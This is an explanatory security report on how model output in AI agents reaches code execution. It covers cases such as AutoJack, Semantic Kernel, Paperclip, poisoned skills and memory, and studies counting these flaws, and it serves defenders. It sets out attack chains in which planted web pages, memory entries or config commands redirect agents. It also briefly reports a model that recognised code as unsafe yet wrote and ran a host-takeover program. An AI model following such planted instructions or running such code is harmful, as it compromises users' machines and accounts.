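A team building a hotel finder on Semantic Kernel might draw a data-flow diagram in which a city name goes into a search and a list of hotels comes out, and nothing in its own code would contradict the diagram. The team probably didn't recognise the filter as an execution surface, even though the framework's developers knew about the danger. Microsoft's fix protects such a team once it upgrades, but the team would still have to look inside the framework to learn that its search evaluates Python.

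The developers knew that the download helper wrote files to the host, since that was its purpose, but they evidently did not intend the model to call it. A threat model based on the intended design would have shown only the developers' code using the helper, and would have looked complete. The misplaced attribute let the model call the function without changing what the function did, so even a careful review of its file-handling code might have missed the exposure. Comparing the tools in the registry with those the team meant to offer would have revealed it.

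The flaw's official classification, path traversal, accurately describes the missing check on the path but omits the accidental exposure of an internal helper, which gave the model control of the path. A team that treated the flaw only as path traversal might add the check but leave another internal helper exposed to the model.

A review of the tool registry would have helped less with the hotel search, because `search_hotels` was supposed to be there and its single text parameter looked harmless. Other execution surfaces have no registry entry at all, as in AutoJack, an attack through untrusted websites described in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

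### Treating parameters as attacker-controlled

These two flaws are the basis for Microsoft's rule that developers should treat model-influenced parameters as attacker-controlled. One advantage is that developers do not have to estimate how easily a particular model can be fooled, because they can design the tool as though the attack has already succeeded.

In the hotel search, following the rule strictly would have drawn the developers' attention to the city name before it became part of an expression. The validator checked the assembled filter, which already mixed the model's text with the framework's code, and had to determine whether it was safe. If the developers had treated the name as hostile, they could have compared it directly with the city in each record. Web developers solved a similar problem in database queries by sending the user's values separately from the SQL, so the database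 never reads them as commands.

The rule doesn't require that solution, though. The developers wrote a validator because they distrusted the filter, so they could have argued that they were already following the rule, but the validator was ineffective.

If the team had applied the rule only to the tools it intended to offer, it would have skipped the download helper's `localFilePath` parameter, because it believed only developers could set that value. If it had started from the actual tool registry, it would have found the parameter and could have asked why a model needed to choose a location on the host. The team might well have then removed the tool, as Microsoft eventually did.

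A tool can follow the rule and still accept values that might be harmful, as some tools must. An agent that writes and runs Python has to accept Python, and no validator can reliably separate all useful programs from all harmful ones. SessionsPythonPlugin already handled its code parameter sensibly by letting the model write almost anything and running it in a sandbox, but its developers did not apply the same caution to the path.

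Following the rule also inconveniences users more in some cases than in others. Quoting a city name properly doesn't affect them, since every real city still works. Restricting downloads to a few folders is less convenient, because a user who wants a file somewhere else has to move it or ask a developer to change the list. That inconvenience seems minor compared with letting a web page influence where an agent writes files.

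Taken literally, the rule covers only parameters, not everything the model influences. The contents of the downloaded file came from code the model wrote, so they remain untrusted even after the helper has approved the path. If another program on the host automatically loads scripts from a permitted folder, the file could still run. A team choosing download folders therefore needs to check which programs read from them and what those programs do with the files.

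## Which execution surfaces are missing from the tool list?

An agent's tool registry would not list a program that loads scripts from a download folder, and it may not list all of the agent's tools either. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* (2026), a user of Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of AI agents, reported that an agent running OpenAI's Codex under Paperclip had read their Gmail account and sent a real email from it. The user had connected Gmail in ChatGPT, but never in Paperclip or separately in Codex. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an agent can inherit tools from the account it runs under, and that a review of Paperclip's settings would not find them.

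### AutoJack

An accurate list of the agent's tools could still have shown no sign of the danger in AutoJack, an attack Microsoft described on 18 June 2026. AutoGen Studio is a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. Developers run it on their own computers to assemble agents and connect them to MCP servers. Microsoft's researchers ran it alongside a small AutoGen agent they had built to open a web address and summarise the page.

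An attacker must first get the agent to open a hostile page, either by giving it the address or by planting an instruction in something it reads. The agent's browser loads the page and runs its JavaScript, as browsers normally do. The script then opens a WebSocket (a two-way connection between a page and a server) to AutoGen Studio on the same computer and sends a command, which AutoGen Studio runs under the developer's account. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator.

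The model only generated a request to open a web address. The command was in the page's script, so a filter on tool calls would have found nothing suspicious, and a log of them would have recorded an ordinary page visit.

AutoGen Studio's developers had relied on three assumptions, and Microsoft considers each resulting flaw a reasonable shortcut in a research prototype.

AutoGen Studio's developers assumed that they could trust connections from the same machine. Other computers can't reach a service that listens only on `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. A web page open in a browser on that machine can still try to connect, so AutoGen Studio also checked the origin, a label that browsers attach to show which site a script came from, and accepted only localhost origins. This stops a hostile page that a person opens in an ordinary tab. But when an agent on the machine runs the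 browser, Microsoft argues, "anything it loads inherits the localhost identity".

That explanation is incomplete, because browsers normally label a script with its own page's address, whoever is operating the browser. The check is weak because many agents can also run code, and a program that makes its own connections can attach any label.

The developers also assumed that the code handling MCP connections would check the caller's identity, so AutoGen Studio's login check skipped those connections. Nobody had written the other check. A developer who turned on login through GitHub protected the rest of the application but left MCP connections open to callers who hadn't logged in, even though the settings showed that login was on.

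Finally, AutoGen Studio's developers assumed that a caller would name only a genuine tool server. Many MCP servers are local programs, so connecting to one means starting it with a command. AutoGen Studio took the command from the connection request and ran it without checking that the program was an MCP server, so a caller could start a command shell instead.

### The confused deputy

Microsoft calls the browsing agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The attacker's server could not reach AutoGen Studio from the internet, but the agent's browser could, and AutoGen Studio could start programs with the developer's permissions.

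Restricting which programs may contact the service might not help, because a developer may want the agent to use it. The service has to determine on whose behalf a request is made, which a localhost address does not show. Microsoft therefore recommends requiring a login even for local control interfaces, and running the browsing agent under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine.

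AutoGen Studio's maintainers made two changes that limit who can supply a command. A separate request now stores the command on the server under a random identifier, and the WebSocket accepts only identifiers that already exist on the server. MCP connections also go through the normal login check, but this doesn't protect a developer who leaves login switched off. Microsoft does not mention a limit on which programs the command can start, but it advises people who build on AutoGen to add an allowlist.

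### Who was exposed to AutoJack

Probably few people were exposed, though slightly more than Microsoft's account suggests. Microsoft says the vulnerable route was never in a release on PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python packages. It inspected version 0.4.2.2, which an ordinary installation provides, and did not find the route there. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release packages from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. The download statistics in pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* also list 0.4.3.dev2, dated 23 July 2025.

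Microsoft's statement is therefore correct for the stable release but not for everything on PyPI. Microsoft says the code that skips the login check, which names the MCP route, came from "the version on PyPI", but it also reports that a search of 0.4.2.2 found no mention of that route, so the code may have come from a pre-release.

Python's installer fetches a pre-release only when a developer asks for one, so an ordinary installation was safe. The people at risk were those who had installed a pre-release and those who had built AutoGen Studio from its GitHub source after the route appeared and before the maintainers fixed it in March 2026. When The Hacker News published its article in June, PyPI still had no fixed version of the pre-releases, so their users had to install from GitHub to get the fix. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

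Other developers have trusted localhost in much the same way. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, designed its local server on the assumption that only Cline's own interface would connect to it, as a researcher explains in TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*. The MCP Ruby SDK, a library for building MCP servers, never checked which site a request came from, according to a July 2026 advisory in GCVE, a public vulnerability database.

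Browser makers are adding protection, but developers can't yet rely on it. Oasis Security (2026), which had found a similar flaw in OpenClaw, reported that Chrome's permission check for local connections did not yet cover WebSockets. Firefox's check did, but it was on by default only for people who had chosen strict tracking protection.

### Paperclip's control plane

AutoGen Studio's vulnerable route was part of its control plane because it started processes. Paperclip's control plane can also start processes, less obviously, through a file import. Paperclip groups agents into "companies", and users can import a company from a bundle of files that describes its agents. One setting selects an adapter, the component that connects an agent to its surroundings. If that setting selects the process adapter, Paperclip's server runs a command from the bundle when someone wakes the agent.

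This is an intended feature, so its safety depends on who can import a bundle. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three flaws that Layani found for Oasis Security in the controls on importing.

The most serious, CVE-2026-41679, affected servers reachable over a network. Only an administrator could create a company directly, but importing a new one required a lesser credential. Anyone could register without verifying an email address and then approve their own request for that credential. A stranger could then import an agent, start it and run a command on the server. In Layani's analysis, the import route's access rule treated an import as moving data, when it installed something that could run. Paperclip now requires an administrator both to create a company and to import a new one.

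Another flaw resembles AutoGen Studio's missing login check. Each part of Paperclip's API had to perform its own access check, and several did not. For example, someone who knew an agent run's ID could read another company's task data. This exposed information but did not directly run anything.

The third flaw affected Paperclip's local mode, which treated every request that arrived through localhost as the administrator's. An attacker could exploit this with DNS rebinding, which GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* covers in detail. DNS translates site names into network addresses. The attacker points one name first to their own server and then to the visitor's computer, and the browser treats both as the same site. The hostile page could then import an agent and wake it. The attack worked if the developer opened the page in an ordinary browser, so it didn't need a browsing agent.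 Paperclip now rejects requests that carry an unfamiliar site name.

Layani's account appeared in August 2026, but some of the details were already public. GitLab's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026) dates the advisory on the missing access checks to 16 April. Version 0.3.1 fixed the local flaw, and version 2026.416.0 fixed the other two.

An attacker could exploit all three without any model output. Two further flaws link Paperclip's configuration to an agent's actions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41208 Detail*, agents could edit their own configuration, including a command that the server later ran while preparing a workspace. An agent following a planted instruction could therefore have written a command for the server to run outside the agent's own environment. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Server package* (2026) describes a similar field for a clean-up command, which the server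 ran when someone archived the workspace. That could happen weeks after the command was written, and the person archiving the workspace would have had no reason to expect a new program to start.

### Skills

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes a skill, an add-on for an agent, as a folder containing a document of instructions and, often, scripts. A user installs a skill by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. The agent then follows the document and can run the scripts with its existing access to the shell, files, network and passwords. A tool registry may still list only the shell tool, even though the skill has changed what the agent is likely to do with it.

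*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces with an automated scanner and flagged 26.1% for at least one vulnerability. The odds of being flagged were 2.12 times as high for skills that included scripts. In a check of 200 skills, about 13% of the scanner's positive results were wrong, and a flagged weakness does not prove bad intent. *Context Matters* (2026) warns that the high rates of malicious skills in marketplaces' own scans may also partly reflect false alarms.

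A skill can also change after a team has reviewed it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that platforms tie a user's approval to a content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. If someone alters a script, the fingerprint no longer matches and the platform can ask for a new review. This wouldn't protect a user who approved a harmful skill, or cover material that a script downloads when it runs.

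### Configuration files

Coding agents read several kinds of file that look like notes or settings. The table draws on *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

| File | When software reads it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Project rules, such as `AGENTS.md` | At the start of a session | The rules enter the model's prompt |
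| Settings that define a hook | At a chosen event, such as just before a tool call | The agent program runs the hook's code |
| List of MCP servers | When the agent program connects to its tools | Local servers start as separate processes |
| Source code with a specially marked comment | While the coding agent Aider is watching the folder | Aider treats the comment as an instruction |

An agent that can write to these files can influence its own later sessions, and sometimes those of colleagues who share the project. It may have a legitimate reason to write to them, since some agents create the first version of `AGENTS.md`. Hooks are particularly easy to miss because their code runs without a tool call from the model. Changes to the list of MCP servers can change the tool registry, so an earlier review of the registry may be out of date.

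Checking all of these files is difficult. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads the MCP settings in a user's profile but misses servers that a project declares in its own folder. A rule file in a subfolder may take effect only when the agent opens something there, according to *Memorix* (2026), so a short test session might never load it. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) adds that agent programs differ in how they load such files and what permissions they give them. A reviewer therefore has to check how the particular program behaves.

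Some of the files are on other people's websites. Many software companies publish an `llms.txt` file, which gives agents brief instructions for installing and using a product. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the security firm Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 outdated or mistaken references to software packages, some to packages that did not exist. Whoever registers a missing name can decide what an agent installs. Pandex published its own test packages, and the first agent ran one within four minutes. The install command looks routine, but what it installs depends on who owns the package name at the time.

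A sandbox may not contain these delayed effects, because trusted programs outside it may act on files that an agent wrote inside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports this problem in several coding agents.

### Memory in later sessions

In the earlier example, the saved note about where to send invoices was harmless until the agent read it again. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests agents for this kind of delay by splitting each attack into two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters a hostile instruction during an ordinary task. In the second, the user makes a legitimate request, and the instruction is no longer in the material the agent is working on. The attacker cannot edit the memory store, so the attack works only if the agent saves the instruction as a lasting rule or the user authorises it.

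*ZoneClaw* (2026) measured how often such attacks succeeded against an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 15 trials in each setting. In one scenario, the planted memory caused the agent to add a hidden recipient to emails. This worked in 80% of trials when a user started the later task and in 60% when the task ran on a schedule. The agent also completed the user's task in every successful case, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem. The percentages are rough because there were so few trials, and Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, but the results show that an attack can survive into a task that runs when nobody is present.

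A developer who tells an agent to remember as much as possible may also make it easier to attack. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studied misleading social posts that agents encounter during background runs. With web search off, the posts influenced a fresh session in 17.8% of cases at the lowest of four levels of prompting to save memories, and in 75.6% at the highest.

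*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains that agents similar to OpenClaw keep memory and configuration in ordinary files and do not check whether anyone has altered them. A skill can add a section to the memory file without going through the model. Restarting the agent does not help, because it reads the file from disk and treats the addition as its own writing. Restricting the agent's memory tool would leave this route open.

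Agents differ in what they keep between tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that OpenHands and four others treat each task as independent. Cline and Gemini CLI save rules they have learned, and OpenCode stores entire sessions, including tool output. Some agents without memory still load user-written instructions, so "no memory" in a product description does not mean that nothing carries over between tasks.

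### Following an output to its later readers

A tool list covers only the first program to receive the model's output. To find the others, a team can trace the output to every program that later loads it or something made from it, including programs that run after the conversation ends. The team can stop tracing a path when the last program only shows text to a person, or when a guard limits what the content can do no matter who wrote it.

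In AutoJack, the path runs from a web address through the browser to the page's script. The attacker wrote the script, but it runs because of the model's output, so the team also has to consider which services the browser can reach. That would have led them to AutoGen Studio, even though the summarising agent had no declared connection to it and no tool for starting programs.

An agent's tool list can show that it writes files without showing what will later run or read them. Suppose an agent adds a script to a shared code repository and the conversation ends. Overnight, an automated test system runs the script with access to the company's deployment keys. The next morning, a colleague's coding agent reads a comment in the script and follows it as an instruction. The test system and the second agent each have their own permissions, which may be wider than the first agent's. Removing the first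 agent's file tool at that point would not stop either of them from reading the script, because it is already in the repository.

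## How common and how serious are these flaws?

The cases so far show how model output can end up running as code, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tend to write up the flaws that make good demonstrations. Nobody has measured what share of agent systems contain an execution surface that their builders overlooked. Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to find, such as applications that fail a test, flaws in public databases and sensitive operations in source code.

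In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues used a tool called LLMSmith to test frameworks, and applications built with them, for remote code execution. Their first results, reported in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), were 13 flaws in six frameworks and 17 vulnerable applications out of 51. Prompt injection could run code on the server in 16 of the 17 and alter a database query in the other. A third is a high proportion, but 51 applications from 2023 are a poor basis for estimating how many agents are vulnerable now.

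### Flaws in public databases

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's database of security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" or "mcp". After looking up the 133 affected packages, they excluded 33 of them, with 35 advisories, as unrelated to language models.

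They then drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260. Two researchers labelled each one using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks published by a security non-profit. Before the two discussed their differences, their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 did.

The most common label was supply chain, on 44 advisories. This may be because the label is so broad: it covers weaknesses in dependencies, and nearly any package in GitHub's database is a dependency of something. Excessive agency (giving a model more freedom or power than is safe) applied to 20 advisories, prompt injection to 18, and improper output handling to 12. Seven advisories had all three of these labels. In one of them, an attacker's text shaped the arguments of a tool call, and the software passed them on for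 execution without adequately checking them. Those seven, or perhaps the 12 labelled improper output handling, are the study's closest approximation to a count of dangerous execution surfaces.

Ma and colleagues, whose five classes of flaw appeared earlier, began with a much broader search. They listed 230 open-source components from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 distinct flaws in those components across three public databases. Five researchers then read the records independently, identified where an attacker's input entered, traced the steps from there to the harm, and judged whether the attack needed a model. They found that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with language models. Of the other 116, only 41 required one.

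Those 41 flaws are 1.4% of the flaws the researchers collected. They report a share of 0.9% (11 out of 1,229) in an older dataset called LLMSCBench. These shares are low partly because both collections include a lot of software with no agent loop, such as general machine-learning libraries. The researchers also left a flaw out of the 41 when the evidence was insufficient. A headline total of "AI vulnerabilities" is therefore a very poor guide to how many involve model output, but the low percentages are not evidence that agents rarely execute harmful output.

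### Severity

Of the 41 flaws that require a model, 21 (51.2%) were critical, the highest of the usual severity ratings. Only about a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected were critical, though another 45% were rated high. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers gathered the data.

How far the 41 exceed other flaws in severity is unclear, because Ma and colleagues give two sets of figures:

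| Comparison group | Extra share of critical flaws, according to the abstract | According to the body |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in LLM software that don't require a model | 15.5 points | 28.8 points |
| Conventional software flaws | 30.3 points | 35.1 points |

For the first row, the abstract implies that about 36% of the comparison flaws were critical, while the body implies about 22%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The body averages over several comparison datasets, so the abstract may use a different selection. A copying error is also possible, since 15.5 appears elsewhere in the paper as a gap in repair rates. The model-dependent flaws are more severe in both versions, which is probably right for this collection, but neither gap is safe to quote on its own.

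The sample is also small. If the 41 were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true figure anywhere from roughly 36% to 66%, rather than at exactly 51.2%. The mix of flaws might well explain some of the gap, because almost half of the 41 involve running generated code or expressions, and code injection tends to receive high scores in any kind of software. A comparison with conventional code injection flaws would be more informative than one with conventional flaws of every type.

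A severity rating describes how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, not how often anyone carries it out. Both Semantic Kernel flaws scored the maximum of 10, but CISA noted no exploitation of either in its early assessments.

A rating also doesn't show how many people run the vulnerable software in a way that attackers can reach. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats estimates that about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet, and that attackers could have run code on more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. Those are about 3% of the reachable copies, and each could give a stranger control of an agent with access to someone's files and passwords.

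### Why 23,866 operations are not 23,866 flaws

Cui ran an automated analyser over the source code of 67 open-source agent projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations, the largest number in this literature. At least one appeared in 65 of the projects.

Agents are built to perform such operations. An agent that saves a report, for example, has to write a file. The analyser counts the line of code that does this whether or not a model can influence it, so Cui calls the operations "candidates" rather than vulnerabilities.

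For 41.15% of the candidates, the analyser could trace a dependency, meaning that a value from the agent's inputs or another outside source might influence the operation. For 12.88%, it could see a possible guard. The proportions vary a great deal by type:

| Operation | Candidates | Traceable dependency | Visible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an external tool | 5,344 | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Writing a file | 5,013 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
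| Reading a file | 4,182 | 65.3% | 25.4% |
| Running a command | 2,722 | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Deleting a file | 583 | 40.3% | 51.3% |
| Evaluating code while the program runs | 55 | 43.6% | 41.8% |

The true share of unprotected operations may be lower than 87%. The analyser mostly follows values within a small stretch of code, so it can miss a check in another file, and it can't detect a container or restricted user account set up at installation. The low figure for external tools may mean only that the checks are inside the tools. The true share could also be higher, because a visible guard may not work, as happened with Semantic Kernel's validator.

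Subtracting one count from the other shows that at least 6,746 candidates had a traceable dependency and no guard that the analyser detected. A reviewer could sensibly start with those, but they are still only places to look for flaws. The totals also depend on the analyser's settings. An earlier version found 531 candidates in five of the projects, and the current version finds 508 in the same code.

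Cui reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 projects under controlled conditions to learn what such operations do in practice. Twenty had protections or limits on their use that made them harmless in the tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was still pending while disclosure continued.

The 22 cases were not a random sample, so finding one vulnerability among them does not imply that there are more than a thousand among the 23,866 candidates. A panel of five AI models had helped to decide which candidates people looked at first, and a case entered the set only if Cui could reproduce it or otherwise tie it to the source code. This selection also makes it hard to interpret why 20 of the 22 cases were guarded when only 13% of all candidates had a visible guard. The analyser may miss most guards, or the cases may be unusually well protected. The exercise does establish that a model's ability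 to reach a powerful operation is often not a vulnerability.

### Flaws that the counts miss

Most of these figures come from public code or public records. A company that finds a flaw in its own in-house agent can fix it without telling anyone, and outsiders can't read the code. In-house agents may be safer than public ones because fewer strangers can reach them, or more dangerous because fewer people have examined them, but there are no data here to show which.

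Even in public projects, many flaws never receive a CVE number. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a search of CVE records found 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers. The researchers also searched the repositories of 100 servers and found 25 security advisories and 147 issues, which are public reports on a project's page. They ended with 53 vulnerabilities, so at least 18 came from outside the CVE search. They excluded servers that generate their tool definitions while running, which are probably among the hardest to review.

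*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collects security problems that OpenClaw users and developers described on Reddit and GitHub, outside the official records. These include faulty settings and failures in particular installations. Many would never lead to an advisory, since the fault may lie in how one person set up the agent.

Bounties affect which flaws people look for. Ma and colleagues took their flaws from general databases, but they took their list of components from huntr, which pays bounties for finding flaws. If larger bounties go to more serious flaws, as is common, people will spend more time looking for flaws that let attackers run code and less on minor ones. That could raise the share of reported flaws that are critical, even if the software itself is no different. The researchers acknowledge that the list may omit components from other sources.

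The number of vulnerabilities a study reports depends as much on its rules for what to count as on its search. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records, close to the 116 in the other MCP study, and kept 24. Part of the difficulty was that "MCP" also stands for unrelated things. Most of the 24 were critical or high in severity, and most were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

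Counts of known flaws vary widely, even for OpenClaw alone. *ASTELD* cites public trackers that listed more than 10 CVEs and more than 100 advisories within five months of the project suddenly becoming popular. The audit in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* started from 602 published GitHub advisories for the period from 31 January to 15 May 2026, but the researchers could recover usable source code for only 446. That total of 602 is about twice what Shifat and colleagues found for all LLM-related packages over the preceding year, so their sample may already represent the field poorly. OpenClaw's high counts could reflect unusually bad code or unusually thorough reporting, since a project looks worse when it publishes more of its flaws.

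Counts can also be too high because the same flaw can get more than one CVE number. The security company JFrog found a prompt injection flaw that allowed code execution in Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into database queries. Tong Liu, the first author of the LLMSmith paper, independently found the same flaw and reported it through huntr. The flaw has two CVE numbers, so anyone who counts them without reading the records will count it twice.

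The main gap for this subject is that a record may not mention a model. Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, the severity and the type of weakness, but none for whether a model is involved, so a keyword search depends on what the person filing the advisory wrote. Suppose an agent uses a library to convert documents, and the model supplies the file name. If someone reports that the library accepts any path, the advisory might describe an ordinary path traversal flaw, and a search for "llm" would miss it. Reading every record by hand, as Ma and colleagues did, helps only if the record or the code shows where the input came from.

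### Old flaws or a new class?

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding error. Code injection was the most frequent type in their 295 advisories, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted saved data), with 22 each. All three types are much older than language models. Ma and colleagues argue that flaws requiring a model are a distinct class, and that earlier studies obscured this by mixing them with conventional flaws in AI software.

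MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, mostly treats these flaws as a familiar kind of weakness. It has an entry for software that fails to check a model's output, CWE-1426, which a working group wrote in the summer of 2024. But in *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, MITRE discourages people from using the entry for real vulnerabilities, partly because the definition may change. It directs them to code injection when software feeds model output into something that executes code. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists just three vulnerabilities with the label. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, lists the entry under both AI-specific and general weaknesses, which suggests that MITRE hasn't settled whether the flaw is specific to AI either.

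MITRE's advice to pick the closest existing CWE label weakens the finding that there is no new type of flaw. Shifat and colleagues tallied the labels that advisories already had. If a flaw did involve a new kind of error, the person filing it would probably have followed MITRE's advice, and the tally would have looked much the same. The tally is therefore good evidence that familiar errors are common in this software, but weaker evidence that there are no new ones.

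MITRE compares many prompt injection flaws to second-order SQL injection, an old attack in which someone stores hostile text in a database and another part of the program later builds a query from it. In both cases, the hostile text comes from a component that the developer may have trusted. The comparison works well at the point where the damage occurs. In the hotel search, properly quoting the city name would have prevented the attack whether the name came from a model, a database or a web form.

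Hostile text is harder to trace through a model than through a database. Text stored in a database usually comes out unchanged, so a defender can look for the same string at both ends. A model can write a command that appears nowhere in the email that prompted it, so a filter on incoming email has no particular string to look for. A tool that follows values through source code can't follow them once the text enters the model.

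Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference matters in practice. On average, AI repair agents fixed 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for other flaws in LLM software. Developers' own fixes for the model-dependent flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14. But the repair gap may have other causes. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times those for other flaws before any adjustment, and 0.776 times after the researchers adjusted for factors such as programming language, severity and year together. They give no margin of error for the adjusted figure. They also don't list the type of coding error among the factors, so some of the gap may come from a different mix of error types in the two groups.

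The two positions are compatible for most recorded cases, because one describes the coding error and the other describes how an attacker reaches it. Even in Ma and colleagues' collection, 65.9% of the flaws have one of four established injection labels. Developers can use decades of advice about injection to repair these flaws, but reviewers searching for them have to treat the model's output as a source of untrusted input, which a checklist written for web forms would not include.

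An agent can cause harm even when there is no coding error to repair. If it reads a planted note and emails an invoice to the wrong address, the email tool may have done exactly what its developers intended, with a valid address and the right permissions. None of the older injection labels describes that well. MITRE has a separate entry, CWE-1427, for prompts that mix outside text with a developer's instructions. According to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail*, the entry has the right level of detail for recording the causes of real vulnerabilities. But the misdirected email can be recorded there only if someone regards it as a software flaw and reports it.

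## Why do teams leave these surfaces out of their threat models?

A team might leave an execution surface out of its threat model for at least six plausible reasons, but hardly anyone has asked teams which of them apply. Researchers mostly infer what developers were thinking from code, advisories and design documents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey on a related question, how software practitioners decide what permissions to give an agent. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes a threat modelling method and claims that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook threats specific to language models, but it provides no measurement to support this.

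### Three failures that look alike

Suppose an agent's file tool opens a password file it should not have read. The team may not have realised that letting the model choose the path was dangerous, or it may have known and written a folder check that didn't work. It may also have accepted the risk, perhaps because users wanted the agent to read any file. The log would look the same in each case. An advisory would probably describe the same path traversal flaw, since advisories don't record whether a model was involved or what the developers knew.

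A better list of execution surfaces helps only teams that didn't recognise the danger. A broken check needs repair or a different design. If a team accepted the risk, someone needs to reconsider that decision and tell the people who bear the risk.

A failed guard in vulnerable code, such as the validator in Semantic Kernel's hotel search, is good evidence that the developers saw the danger. A missing guard is weaker evidence that they didn't, because they may have accepted the risk or expected someone else to deal with it.

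A project's tests can also help explain why its developers missed a surface. OpenClaw's connection to Telegram let people instruct the agent if their username was on an approved list. Telegram users can give up a username, and somebody else can then claim it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project had a test confirming that the agent accepted people by username. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result. They had evidently intended the agent to match usernames, but hadn't considered that a username could pass to someone else.

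### Output classed as content

A team that thinks of model output as content will check it for offensive, false or confidential text, and will probably see moderation as the right defence. Microsoft argues against this view in its account of the Semantic Kernel flaws, writing that vulnerabilities in agents are "no longer just a content issue". It presumably expected some readers to hold the view, but it gives no figures on how many teams do.

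Four of OpenClaw's advisories offer indirect support. They describe flaws in which the program added outside text, including Slack channel details and log headers, to the prompt. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from the code that the developers treated this text as information and did not consider that someone might write it to resemble instructions. These flaws concern what the model reads, so they show only that developers can mistake instructions for information. A team that makes this mistake might still think carefully about what the model writes.

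Safeguards on a model's text may not stop harmful code from running. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a commercial platform where customers build their own agents. When asked for a program that would give an outsider control of the host, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging page where users could run their own tools without going through the model, so a filter on the model's output would not have applied there.

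Teams may leave out a surface because they think of the model output it receives as prose. This explanation is more convincing for surfaces that look like text handling, such as a search filter or a chat window that loads images, than for tools that run commands. Many developers of command tools build filters for the input, as OpenClaw's developers did, so it is hard to believe that they think of it as prose.

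### Operations hidden inside a framework

In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) report scanning dozens of agent codebases. In the vast majority, user input passed through the model and into tools with effectively no validation. They blame the design of agent frameworks more than careless developers, because frameworks make it very easy to connect a model to tools but provide no trust boundaries by default. They used their own scanning tool and give no exact counts, so "vast majority" is only a rough estimate.

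Both Semantic Kernel flaws fit this explanation because a default setting hid the call to `eval` and a label in the source code exposed the download helper.

But hiding code in a framework can also make software safer, because developers can put a check in one place and fix it once. OpenClaw connected to 15 messaging platforms, and its developers wrote separate code to recognise senders on each. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake of trusting a name that its owner could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13.

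A framework doesn't have to be involved either. IBM's researchers also tested a bug-fixing assistant whose developers had built its command tool with Python's standard module for starting programs, so nothing hid the operation from them. Abstraction probably causes omissions mainly when developers can't tell from the name or documentation of shared code that it runs something.

### Unreviewed code between reviewed parts

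According to Zhang and colleagues, people usually argue for a local agent's safety one component at a time. They might say that the model is well trained, that someone has checked the add-on skills, and that a sandbox confines the shell. None of these arguments covers the code that connects these components. For example, if that code runs a skill's setup program before it checks permissions, the check comes too late.

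An attacker could combine three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high in severity, to get from a tool call to running any command on the user's computer. A tool call could specify which server OpenClaw connected to, and OpenClaw sent its access token to that server. Anyone with the token could then change the list of commands the agent was allowed to run. Suwansathit and colleagues consider each underlying assumption reasonable when nobody is attacking, so a reviewer who looked at one part at a time could easily have underestimated the danger.

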